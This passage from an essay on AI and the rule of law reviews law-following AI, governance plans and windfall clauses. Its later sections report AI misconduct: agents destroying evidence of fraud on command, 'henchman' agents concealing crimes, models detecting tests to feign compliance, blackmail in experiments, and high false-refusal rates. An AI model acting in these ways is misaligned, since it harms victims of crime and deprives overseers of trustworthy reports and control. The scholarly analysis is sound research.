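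Aidid and Alarie reply, in Markou's account, that this argument defends complexity that benefits judges and lawyers but harms ordinary people, and that AI would use the same established rules and facts as any court. That is a good reply to anyone who values the law's mystery for its own sake, but Markou's newer argument, that automation moves discretion instead of removing it, is harder to answer. Somebody has to choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide what counts as an exception. Citizens can watch a trial, but they have much less access to the contracts and design meetings where officials and suppliers make these choices.

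Robodebt, an Australian scheme that Markou cites, shows how much can depend on one technical choice. From 2015 the government used software to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job and then honestly claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The government demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people before it conceded in court in 2019 that the method was unlawful.

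Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a good model would probably have noticed the mistake. But the case still shows why it helps if courts work differently from the agencies they review, since a judge running the benefits office's software would have ruled against the claimants.

Markou also argues that courts can break with a precedent while applying it to a new situation, whereas a model trained on thousands of old cases changes only slightly when a new one is added. This objection was strong against the statistical software of 2016, but it is much weaker against current models, which can read a new ruling on the day it appears and apply it to the next case.

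In *The Rule of Law After Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Katie Szilagyi (2026) argues that people use law to tell stories about the society they live in and the one they want. On this view, AI trained on a biased past would turn interpretation into mere administration. A model trained on American judgments up to 1953 would probably have predicted that segregated schools were lawful, because the Supreme Court had upheld segregation in 1896. In 1954 the Court ruled the other way. Legislatures can change the law when courts do not, but in much of the South the people whom segregation harmed most could not vote.

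### When going to law costs nothing

Yuval Feldman, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, agrees with Becher and Alarie that more people should have access to justice. But *More AI, More Law, Fewer Norms?* (2026), Feldman's review of their book, argues that informal norms govern much of social life, and that some survive only because formal law is slow and expensive.

In the 1980s the legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that ranchers in Shasta County, California, and their neighbours settled almost all disputes over stray cattle without using the law. They kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom a favour, and thought it unneighbourly to sue. If an AI agent had offered to file a free claim for every broken fence, some of them would probably have accepted, and a single claim could have ended an exchange of favours that took years to build.

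Feldman also expects AI to detect some wrongs much more easily than others. A missed rent payment shows up in a tenant's bank records on the day it is due, but a landlord's bullying may leave no record. Easier enforcement would then fall mainly on the tenant, even if the software had no bias. People who let machines detect and judge misconduct may also become worse at judging it themselves.

Feldman would therefore decide separately for each use whether AI should act as an enforcer, a witness, a facilitator or a corrective. In the tenant's case, AI might keep a reliable record of complaints about damp and help the landlord and tenant talk, without filing a claim for each late payment. This is a sensible way to limit the damage. But informal norms can also protect bullies, and forbearance may feel like having no rights to a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer.

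The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey are far more pessimistic. They argue that AI systems, by their design, erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people, and they call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". The closing warning quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) is slightly milder, predicting dissolution only "without rules to mitigate AI's cancerous spread". If rules could prevent this, the outcome depends on how people use AI as well as on its design. In *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* (2026), Perlman finds the argument provocative but questions its method.

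A conclusion this sweeping needs a comparison with how institutions work without AI. American courts already excluded most people who could not afford a lawyer, and the rise in settlements that Shah and Levy found suggests that chatbots have helped some of them gain access. The argument is more convincing about the erosion of expertise, because if junior staff never learn to draft, courts will eventually have nobody who can check what AI writes.

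### Did people need general rules only because of human limits?

Vincent Chiao, a law professor at the University of Toronto, questions whether the rule of law would still be worth having. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture abstract, argues that general rules help people work around their limited capacity to remember and process information, their tendency towards bias and favouritism, and their difficulty coordinating in large numbers. Advanced AI does not share these limits, so it might let people do without such rules, and the rule of law might lose value as other technologies served the same purposes.

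A minimum driving age is a typical rule of this kind. Some 15-year-olds would drive safely and some 40-year-olds do not, but testing everyone's judgment thoroughly would cost too much, so legislators use age as a rough substitute. If AI could assess each person accurately and cheaply, the age limit would only add mistakes.

This argument is persuasive for rules that stand in for facts that are hard to establish. It is less so for rules that people use to plan, because the people under the law would still have human limits even if the judge did not. For example, a 14-year-old can count on being allowed to drive at 17, but cannot count on passing an assessment that does not exist yet.

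The argument is weakest where rules exist to restrain power. The German registrar who withheld a birth certificate did so on the Gestapo's orders, not for lack of information. A system that decides each case on its merits, with no fixed rules, also leaves citizens with no rule to cite when it treats them badly. In Weingast's model, they need a shared standard to know when to resist. Chiao's suggestion is again a choice between the best laws and the best man, with a machine in place of the man. It is much safer if people can be sure whose interests the machine serves.

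Corey Yung, a law professor at the University of Kansas, thinks most of this debate is old. Yung's *The End of Law* (2026) describes a progression from the rule of men to the rule of law, then to large bureaucratic legal systems, and now perhaps to a "Rule of Machines". At each stage, people were trying to reduce the effect of human failings. People who welcome consistent algorithms share the hopes of legal formalists, who wanted judges to apply rules without personal judgment. Those who fear machines without empathy repeat the old complaint that law applied this way is unjust. Even the worry that a language model cannot understand law revives a dispute over whether law is a system of meanings or a social practice.

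The history supports Yung. Deakin and Markou recount that in 1685 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped people in a dispute would one day say "Let us calculate". Surden (2024), in *The Law of Conservation of Judgment*, traces the wish to limit human judgment in court back at least to Jeremy Bentham, and notes that in its strongest versions, the wish was for law that a machine could apply. Yung wants to separate these inherited problems from the new ones. Opaque reasoning and rigid rules are mostly inherited. Perfect enforcement and the use of a single model at every stage of the law look new, because even the most ambitious formalist had to rely on thousands of separate officials, any of whom might disagree.

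### What would count as people taking part

Many proposals for AI in law keep a human in charge of the final decision. Avery ran experiments on whether this satisfies the public. Participants all read the same court opinion about the permitted uses of a park. Some were told that the court had worked alone, others that it had used AI for research, and others that AI had done the research and drafting while the court merely approved the result.

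Participants gave the AI-drafted opinion significantly less moral authority. Using AI only for research also reduced it, though by less, and experiments with statutes produced similar results. Avery acknowledges that these are a few surveys with modest samples. People may also get used to AI, as they have to online banking. A court could avoid the effect by hiding its use of AI, but that would mislead the public about how it makes decisions.

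Public opinion cannot settle the question, since people might trust a court that ignores them or distrust one that listens. Avery describes a woman who contests a fine in a small claims court. An AI system could apply the rules to her case correctly. But a hearing is also supposed to give her somebody who will listen, explain what they made of her arguments and take responsibility for the decision. Some of the scholars Avery discusses add that judges should have to live under the law they apply, which an AI judge does not.

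One useful test is whether the human official could have decided differently. The official needs enough time and knowledge to find a mistake, and must be able to correct it without being punished. A signature alone doesn't show that these conditions were met. Avery cites research in which people deferred to AI on moral decisions and felt less responsible for the result, so a judge who approves drafts all day may gradually stop thinking through the decisions.

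Courts could test whether judges who review AI drafts are still deciding cases. An administrator could slip 100 drafts with serious errors into a judge's normal work and count how many the judge catches. A judge who catches 90 is still deciding cases, but if the judge catches only five, the AI is deciding them, even if the law gives the judge the final word.

Legislators could take the same kind of test on AI-drafted bills, but lawmaking also requires people to bargain. Avery worries that a tool that produces finished statutes could replace the negotiation through which different groups get some of what they want. The Porto Alegre council passed its law on water meters unanimously, so little bargaining was lost there. An AI-drafted pension reform, however, would set how much the young pay to support the old. If legislators voted on that draft without arguing over the amount, they would not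 really have made the law.

Judges can keep a real part in the system without hearing every case. If civil filings in American federal courts rose tenfold, to 3 million a year, judges could hear a random tenth in full and leave the rest to AI. If the AI got 1 per cent of cases wrong, about 3,000 of its mistakes would fall within that tenth, enough for the judges to notice a pattern. But about 27,000 people outside the sample would also get a wrong decision, and they would need a right to have a person review it.

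## What could keep legal institutions working?

A right to have a person review an AI system's decision offers little protection if the AI agents that carry out decisions will also carry out illegal ones. Governments have obeyed the law partly because soldiers, clerks and police officers might refuse an illegal order, and AI agents could replace those people. The most direct remedy is to build AI agents that also refuse illegal orders.

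### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this idea. A law-following AI is an agent designed to refuse illegal acts, even when its user orders them or would benefit from them. It is otherwise loyal to its user. An "AI henchman" is also loyal, but it breaks the law whenever that serves its user's interests.

An AI henchman would still obey most laws most of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who drives carefully because a police stop would be far worse than a late delivery. But it could be a better criminal than most people. It would not betray its user for a shorter sentence, its memory could be erasable, and it might hide a crime even from the user, who could then honestly deny knowing about it. Every legal limit makes an agent slightly less useful to the person giving the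 orders, so some buyers would prefer henchmen, and developers would have a commercial reason to supply them.

In one of the article's scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI hacking agents to kill her opponent. Human officers would have a legal duty to refuse the order.

In another scenario, a prisoner needs daily medicine to keep his sight. A warden who wants to punish him forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the damage is permanent. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, but the statute applies only to a "person", and an AI warden is not one. If the warden is an AI, the state is immune from lawsuits, and the medical staff believed the note, he has nobody to sue.

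### Duties without rights

The law currently imposes duties only on persons, so AI agents have none. O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating AI agents as "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it, it would be reasonable to require it to retract its blade. Developers and users would also remain responsible.

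Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents in Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts. These are not legal persons, but they have their own tax identity and assets, and regulators can penalise them or close them down. Without being a legal person, an AI agent could likewise have a pool of money from which courts could take fines. But every such fund has a licensed manager, so the precedent is much less help with an agent that nobody admits to running.

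Legal scholars and computer scientists criticised the idea from both sides at a meeting in Cambridge, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Some feared that it would shift blame from developers to their products. Others doubted that a court could fairly judge an agent that had no lawyer and no right to appeal, which O'Keefe and his co-authors accept. (A few wanted to go further and give AI systems private-law rights.)

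Many offences also require intent. A court might infer an AI agent's intent from its instructions and written reasoning, as juries infer a person's intent from their conduct. Or legislators could write a separate code for agents and leave out the intent requirement. An agent that obtained someone's property through a false statement would then commit an offence, whatever it intended. The second approach is simpler, and it suits a law meant to prevent harm rather than blame a machine.

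### Fear of punishment and acceptance of rules

The proposal reflects one side of an old dispute about why people obey the law. In 1832 the English jurist John Austin defined law as commands backed by the threat of punishment. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences for himself. Hart thought these accounts left out people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and criticise others for breaking it, an attitude he called the "internal point of view". Someone who stops at a red light on an empty road with no camera may well have this attitude.

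An AI henchman, which obeys the law only when doing so serves the person it works for, resembles Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man," who cares about the law only because of the penalties for breaking it. A law-following AI acts as if it accepted the law as a standard for its own conduct, which H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, whether or not it has any inner life.

Someone who obeys the law only to avoid punishment will break it when the gain exceeds *p* × *s*, where *p* is the chance of punishment and *s* is how much they would mind it. Suppose such an official would gain $50,000 from an illegal act, faces a 10 per cent chance of prison, and would pay $1 million to avoid prison. The expected punishment is $100,000, so the official obeys. For an AI agent that does not mind deletion or loss, *s* is zero, and better detection will not deter it. If an AI agent does mind but has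 copies in many countries and nobody can switch them all off, *p* is close to zero.

An AI henchman would at least care whether its user went to prison, but that is little protection against lawbreaking if the user is a head of government with legal immunity and the power to pardon others. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that an agent trained to be loyal might "fear" disloyalty more than any penalty a court could impose.

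Designing agents to obey the law avoids this calculation. The law already does something similar with organisations. American states grant charters only to companies with lawful purposes, and the FBI generally does not hire people with felony convictions. Developers could in principle go much further with an AI agent, because they can shape its dispositions directly instead of choosing among applicants.

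### Which laws, and what to do when they are unclear

O'Keefe and colleagues think it matters most that agents obey basic tort law and the central parts of constitutional and criminal law. They do not want agents to obey every law perfectly, and they leave open which other laws agents should follow and how much risk of breaking the law an agent may take.

One method discussed at the Cambridge workshop has the agent predict what a court would decide. The agent should accept a lower chance of illegality when the possible harm is greater. If a shop's agent sees a 10 per cent chance that a court would find an advertisement misleading, it might reasonably publish the advertisement and correct it later if necessary. A police agent with the same doubt about searching a home should stop and ask a judge, because nobody can undo a search.

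Holmes defined law as a prediction of what courts will do. A law-following AI might find out what the law is by predicting court rulings, as Holmes's "bad man" does, and decide whether to obey it by treating law as a standard for its own conduct, as Hart described. Predicting rulings gives bad results when the courts are bad. An agent that accurately predicted German judgments in 1937, for example, would have concluded that the Gestapo could do as it liked.

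An agent also can't refuse to help with a crime it doesn't recognise. A user could divide a kidnapping among several agents, so that one finds an address, another rents a van and a third studies the victim's routine. Each task might look lawful to the agent doing it.

### A condition on government money

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan firmly support requiring AI agents to be designed to follow the law when they carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and imprisonment for the government. They suggest that Congress make this design a condition of funding. Before deploying an agent, an agency would have to prove, by a specified test, that the agent obeys the law. They take no firm position on whether private users should have to use law-following agents, since victims can sue those users.

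Machines that refuse illegal orders could restore much of the check that is lost when machines replace officials. In the earlier example, each of 20 people had a 10 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, and replacing 18 of them with obedient machines raised the order's chance of success from 12 to 81 per cent. If the 18 machines are instead copies of one law-following model that recognises the order as illegal nine times in ten, the order succeeds only when the model misses it and both remaining people obey. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.81, or about 8 per cent, slightly lower than the 12 per cent with 20 people. The danger is that all 18 copies would make the same mistake at once.

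The condition would depend on Congress's support. A president whose party controlled Congress might get it repealed, or argue that it interfered with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. An agency that held its own copy of a model could also retrain it after the test, so Congress would need inspectors who could check that the agent in use was the one that had passed the test.

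False refusals might undermine the rule more than any plot could. Suppose one order in 10,000 is illegal, and an agent refuses 99 per cent of illegal orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would rightly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse 9,999. Officials would see that about 99 per cent of its refusals were mistakes and would soon demand a way to override them. Reported rates of false refusal have been much higher than 1 per cent. In OpenAI figures cited by O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, complied with only 71 to 85 per cent of the requests it should have accepted. In war, a weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers who depend on it, according to the workshop report.

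A simpler rule would bar AI agents from these posts. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt this is wise, because the public would lose the benefits, foreign rivals might still use them, and governments may need AI to supervise other AI.

### Do current models obey the law?

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws and ranks this requirement above instructions from developers and users. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised constitution no longer incorporates such texts.

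The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies more on judgment than law-following AI would. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the rule of law alongside other values and to support checks and balances even where the law does not require them. It also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This approach covers more conduct than law-following AI would, but Claude's behavior is harder to predict.

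Written instructions do not guarantee that AI systems will obey them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face despite the company's Model Spec, although they were taking a hacking test at the time.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also tested how agents behave when nobody asks them to break the law. It gave seven models from mid-2025 600 harmless-looking requests in six areas of EU law, including data protection, copyright and consumer protection. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3 per cent of runs, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 per cent. Larger models did no better, since the smallest of three Qwen models outscored the other two. Giving Gemini the text of the relevant law made almost no difference, which suggests that ignorance of the law was not the main problem.

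The scores are rough. Lichkovski and colleagues expanded 60 hand-written requests into 600, which lowered the requests' quality. In the worst category, they also discarded about 70 per cent of runs because the agents didn't use the necessary tool.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It had agents build websites, design merchandise and prepare investor presentations, and the agents chose copyrighted works even though free alternatives were available. Open-weight models did so more often when users expressed certain preferences or when the task simulated time pressure.

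Models differ much more when the crime is obvious. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive orders a company's AI agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violent crime. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed in all ten runs, DeepSeek v3.2 in nine and Grok-4 in five. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, and Claude sometimes tried to warn employees or the authorities. Ten refusals in one scenario are encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that obeyed one such order in five would still refuse ten in a row about 11 per cent of the time.

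*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports the test closest to the dispute between Holmes and Hart. Okamoto and colleagues ran 12 models as chatbots that buy goods for a company, and gave them a regulation that conflicted with what the user wanted. Under identical conditions, compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models. Some treated the rule as binding however it was worded. Others, as Holmes's "bad man" might, broke it when the penalty was low or when it did not read as a command. The paper concludes that choosing a model is itself a governance decision.

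Most of the named models are now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The two kinds of failure still need different remedies. An agent that destroys evidence on request needs to be more strongly inclined to refuse, while one that breaks data protection law during routine work first has to notice that a legal question has come up.

### Feigned obedience

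Hernandez Delgado's main objection is that an agent might only pretend to follow the law. In experiments, capable models have recognised tests and changed their behaviour to pass them, and some have blackmailed people despite explicit instructions not to. An agent could therefore earn a certificate through "performative compliance", then break the law once supervision weakened.

An agent that recognises every test will pass them all, so more testing helps only if the agent sometimes mistakes a test for real work. If it does so in one test in 1,000 and breaks the law in that test, 3,000 tests will catch it about 95 per cent of the time. Testers would therefore need thousands of cases that look just like the agent's normal work. Hernandez Delgado also proposes monitoring agents after deployment and limiting what they can do.

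O'Keefe and his co-authors would rather have AI follow the law than moral values because elected legislatures make the law, anyone can look it up, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. Hernandez Delgado replies that none of this makes it technically easier to build an agent that obeys. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, and one that follows its spirit must understand human purposes, which is also what makes moral values so hard to teach. This objection is largely right, although the law is still a more legitimate standard for developers to use.

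### Unjust, conflicting and rewritten laws

It is good for AI systems to obey the law only if the law is tolerable. Kolt and colleagues write that a well-designed system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They also accept that AI systems which choose the laws they obey could erode the rule of law. One possible answer is to require them to follow international human rights law as a minimum. A duty to refuse illegal orders also doesn't oblige an AI system to carry out every legal one, so a developer can add further grounds for refusal. These conflict with the law only when it requires something terrible.

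Countries' laws also conflict. An AI agent might follow the law of the place where its user lives, where its servers are, or where the people it affects live. Following the strictest law doesn't work when one country requires what another forbids. For example, an American court can order a company to hand over emails stored in Germany that EU privacy law may prevent it from sending. A company can consult its lawyers and negotiate, but millions of agents would need a standing rule, and whoever wrote it would decide which country's law prevailed.

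The hardest case is a government that changes the law to suit itself. Kolt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the rules law-following AI agents obey update automatically when legislators amend a statute. But the German law of February 1936 that put the Gestapo beyond review was also an amendment, and law-following agents that accepted it would have immediately stopped objecting to the Gestapo.

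Developers could keep AI agents from applying new laws that weaken courts or elections by freezing the law the agents follow at a certain date, but a private company would then be overruling parliament. A better compromise would be to delay only those laws. Agents would apply other new laws at once, but would accept these only after an independent court had upheld them or voters had chosen a new legislature. Somebody would have to decide which laws to delay, and the safeguard would fail if the government already controlled the court. The legislature could also publish its statutes with a digital signature that the executive could not forge, so that a minister could not add a law to the agents' copy.

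### Courts and regulators with their own AI

Even law-following agents need outside supervision. O'Keefe and colleagues cite AI safety researchers who expect people will eventually be unable to judge a capable system's actions without help from AI they trust. A regulator could use its own models to read a company's logs, search them for illegal patterns that no single entry reveals, and test the company's agents on realistic cases. A court could use its own model to check each side's AI-written evidence.

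Britain started early, creating what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute's researchers test companies' models, but they mostly rely on the companies' consent to do so.

The main weakness of using AI to supervise AI companies is that those companies build the best models. A regulator that investigated a developer with the developer's own model would be relying on the company it was investigating, and might also be sending it the evidence. Open-weight models that run on the regulator's computers avoid this, but they are usually weaker.

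Governments whose AI is weaker than a company's can partly make up for it by putting the burden of proof on the company. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is law-abiding enough to deploy. Checking an argument is usually easier than producing one, but a much more capable system might write a false argument whose flaws the regulator's model could not find.

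### Different models for different branches of government

If the police, the courts and the public auditors all use one company's model, somebody who plants a secret loyalty in that model controls all three. If they used models from separate developers, plotters would have to tamper with several companies' models without any of the companies noticing. A judge's model would also have no built-in bias toward approving what the police's model had done.

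The separation between the courts' AI and the executive has to cover money and contracts as well as software. If a ministry chose and paid for the courts' model, it could replace one that produced inconvenient advice. Courts would need their own budgets, their own technical staff and computers that the executive could not switch off.

Only a few companies make the best models, so a small country might not find three suitable suppliers, and a merger could end the separation between them without much notice. Models from different companies can still miss the same problems, so using separate suppliers protects better against sabotage than against shared errors.

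### People who can refuse

Legislatures could reserve some posts for people, especially those where an order leads directly to force, such as arresting someone, firing a weapon or cutting off a court's funds. American launch crews already follow this principle, since one officer cannot launch a missile alone.

It matters who holds these posts. If a ruler filled all 20 posts in the earlier example with loyalists who each had only a 2 per cent chance of refusing, the illegal order would fail 33 per cent of the time instead of 88. Independent appointments and rules against dismissing people for refusing would therefore matter as much as the number of posts. American soldiers already have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse, but O'Keefe and colleagues describe the extent of that right as unclear.

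People in reserved posts also need to know what they are approving. The medical staff in the prison example could have refused to withhold the medicine, but the AI warden deceived them. An official who sees only an AI system's summary of a case could be deceived in the same way. People in these posts would therefore need evidence from a source that the system giving the orders does not control. The state would also have to pay for staff who seem unnecessary when there is no crisis, and military rivals may gain an advantage by reacting faster.

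### Emergency powers that expire

A ruler who wants to escape legal limits often declares an emergency first. The German decree of 28 February 1933 had no expiry date and stayed in force until 1945. Legislators can reduce this danger by deciding before a crisis who may declare an emergency, what powers it brings and when it ends.

South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60 per cent, so the powers become harder to keep over time. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. That rule had been in place for 37 years when legislators used it against President Yoon in 2024, so they knew which vote they needed.

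Emergency powers are easier for a legislature to check if they expire unless it renews them. In the United States, a 1976 statute let Congress end a national emergency by a vote of both houses, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such votes invalid unless the president had a chance to veto them. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. If emergencies had expired by default, Trump would have needed both houses to vote to continue it.

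AI agents built to follow the law could make it much harder for a government to ignore the expiry date on emergency powers. The agents could be designed to stop using those powers on the twenty-first day unless they received a renewal signed by the legislature. The limit would then not depend on officials having the courage to refuse orders, but someone would have to keep the president from getting the signing key. The legislature would also need a way to meet and vote if a real emergency put its building or network out of use. Even 21 days may be far too long if AI agents can arrest the opposition in one night, so the most dangerous powers would need limits measured in hours.

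## Which governance plans depend on law, and what if it weakens?

Most plans for governing AI depend on someone making a company or government do what it promised, perhaps decades later, when AI may have changed who is stronger. These plans need much more from courts than AI agents that stop using emergency powers on a fixed date, which need very little. To judge how far a plan depends on enforcement, we can ask when the duty falls due, who enforces it, against whom, and whether the enforcer will still be the stronger party by then.

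| Plan | When the duty falls due | Who enforces it | Against whom | Is the enforcer still stronger then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for new models | Before training or release | A regulator | Developers | Probably, within its own country |
| Ban on superintelligence | Before anyone builds it | Prosecutors | Developers | Yes, if they can find the project |
| Liability and taxes | After each harm, or every year | Courts and tax authorities | Companies and owners | At first, but perhaps less each year |
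| Windfall clause | After profits become enormous | Charities, through the courts | One of the world's richest companies | Doubtful |
| Company trust | When safety and profit conflict | Trustees, directors and shareholders | Executives | Only if staff and investors accept the decision |
| Public shareholding | Shares now, dividends later | The state, through the courts | Directors | Yes for the shares, doubtful for the dividends |
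| Basic income | Every month, indefinitely | Voters and courts | The government | While the government needs its citizens |
| Treaty | Continuously | Other states | States | Until one state gets far ahead |
| Promise to an AI system | After the system has cooperated | A human trustee, or nobody | The developer | While courts still bind developers |

Whether a governance plan would still work if the law weakened depends mostly on when the plan relies on the law. A regulator that refuses a licence in 2027 would face a company that still needs staff, a bank and electricity. A charity that sues for its share of the profits after AI has transformed the economy may face a company that can do without the charity's goodwill, the country's workers and perhaps the country's courts.

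### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extreme. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed the idea. Its illustrative version works like income tax brackets, except that the brackets are set as shares of world output. In its example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, about 1.9% of that year's world output of $268 trillion.

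| Profits as a share of world output | Share owed | Profits in the bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None | $268 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | None |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The company would owe almost 10 per cent of its profits. When O'Keefe and his co-authors wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company that had reached even the second bracket. Alphabet's 2025 profits of more than $130 billion were slightly over 0.1 per cent of world output, so a clause signed in 2020 might now be producing its first small payments.

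A company might sign because the promise costs little at the time. Suppose that in 2020 it saw a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing $488 billion in 2060, and discounted future costs by 5 per cent a year. The expected cost of the promise would have been about $70 million in 2020 terms. In return, the company might recruit idealistic researchers more easily and face less pressure for harsh regulation. Signing gets less attractive as a windfall becomes more likely, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive.

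They were fairly confident that the contract would bind in ordinary times. Delaware courts judge a company's gifts by what directors could reasonably expect when they made the commitment, and shareholders would have about three years from signing to challenge it. *England & Wales & Windfalls* likewise finds no serious obstacle in English directors' duties. The clause could cover subsidiaries to stop a company from avoiding payment by moving profits between them. It would also start with small payments, partly because a company that had already paid for years would struggle to argue that it had never meant to be bound.

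O'Keefe and colleagues were much less confident about what would happen after a windfall. They accept that a company this rich could outspend its opponents in court, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and legislators. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the charities' lawyers, giving the charities shares in the company, and giving them access to any AI that would help the company in court. But if the company refused to share that AI, the charities might have to sue for access without its help. They describe the survival of the rule of law as a broader problem that their project could not solve.

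An essay on English law, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, argues that a company close to a windfall would usually do better to break the contract. If it owes *D*, expects a court to make it pay with probability *p*, and would lose *c* in legal fees, customers and staff by refusing, it gains by refusing whenever

*pD* + *c* < *D*

With *D* at $488 billion and *p* at 40 per cent, the company would have to lose more than $293 billion in other ways before paying became cheaper. It could spend $100 billion on lawyers and lobbyists and still expect to lose less than if it paid. By comparison, the entire US federal court system costs roughly $9 billion a year.

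The company could also break the promise before it had earned anything, for example by selling its technology to a company that had not signed. A judge would then have to estimate what the charities had lost, and English courts award nothing for a loss they consider "remote speculation". They also won't order a company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit. But suppose the technology has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion, and sells for a fair price of $50 billion. Under their example brackets, the company would owe nothing on that amount.

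*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages, though the company would push for experts who doubted that a windfall was likely. It also recommends promising shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. These changes would help most before the windfall, when the amount owed is still speculative. Afterwards the company owes a definite sum, but it is uncertain whether anyone can make it pay.

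A windfall would not automatically make a company too powerful for a large state to control. In the example, the company earns just under 2 per cent of world output, while the US federal government now collects taxes worth more than 4 per cent of it. A government that wanted the money could probably get it. But it might not want to enforce this contract, because the clause is meant to benefit people all over the world, and the government could instead tax the profits and spend the money at home. The proposal does not reject taxes in principle, and would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

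The windfall clause would be especially hard to enforce because the event that makes the payment due also makes the company powerful. Courts' record against ordinary companies is therefore a poor guide to whether they could enforce it. Early payments would also be a weak test of whether a company would keep its promise, because they would be small. A company with profits just below 1 per cent of world output would owe less than 1 per cent of those profits, and paying that would not show that it would later give up a tenth.

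### What companies have promised since

No leading AI company has publicly signed a windfall clause. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigning anything above that to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, long before any payment fell due, and the nonprofit now holds a 26 per cent stake. If OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, the nonprofit will get less than the cap would have given it. But it already owns the shares, whereas the cap was a promise about a distant future that the company and the officials supervising it could renegotiate.

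By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and sketching ways to share their wealth (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, 2026). Anthropic planned a public benefit fund that would start with 5 per cent of the company's shares, and the board could add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Shareholders still had to approve the plan, and Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund. The first 5 per cent would be hard to take back. The later additions would be closer to a windfall clause, but the board could choose whether to make them.

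### Charters and trusts

A company can also try to constrain itself through its corporate structure. Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. A company belonging to the founders casts 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters.

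The trust's designers saw that it would matter more as the company grew more powerful. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust, but *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the required majority rises over time as the technology becomes more powerful. This is a sensible answer to the problem that defeats the windfall clause. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong this protection is, because the trust agreement is not public (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

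It is also unclear who would go to court if the trust failed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the trust agreement lets the company and some long-standing shareholders enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. Members of the public endangered by an unsafe model could not bring that claim.

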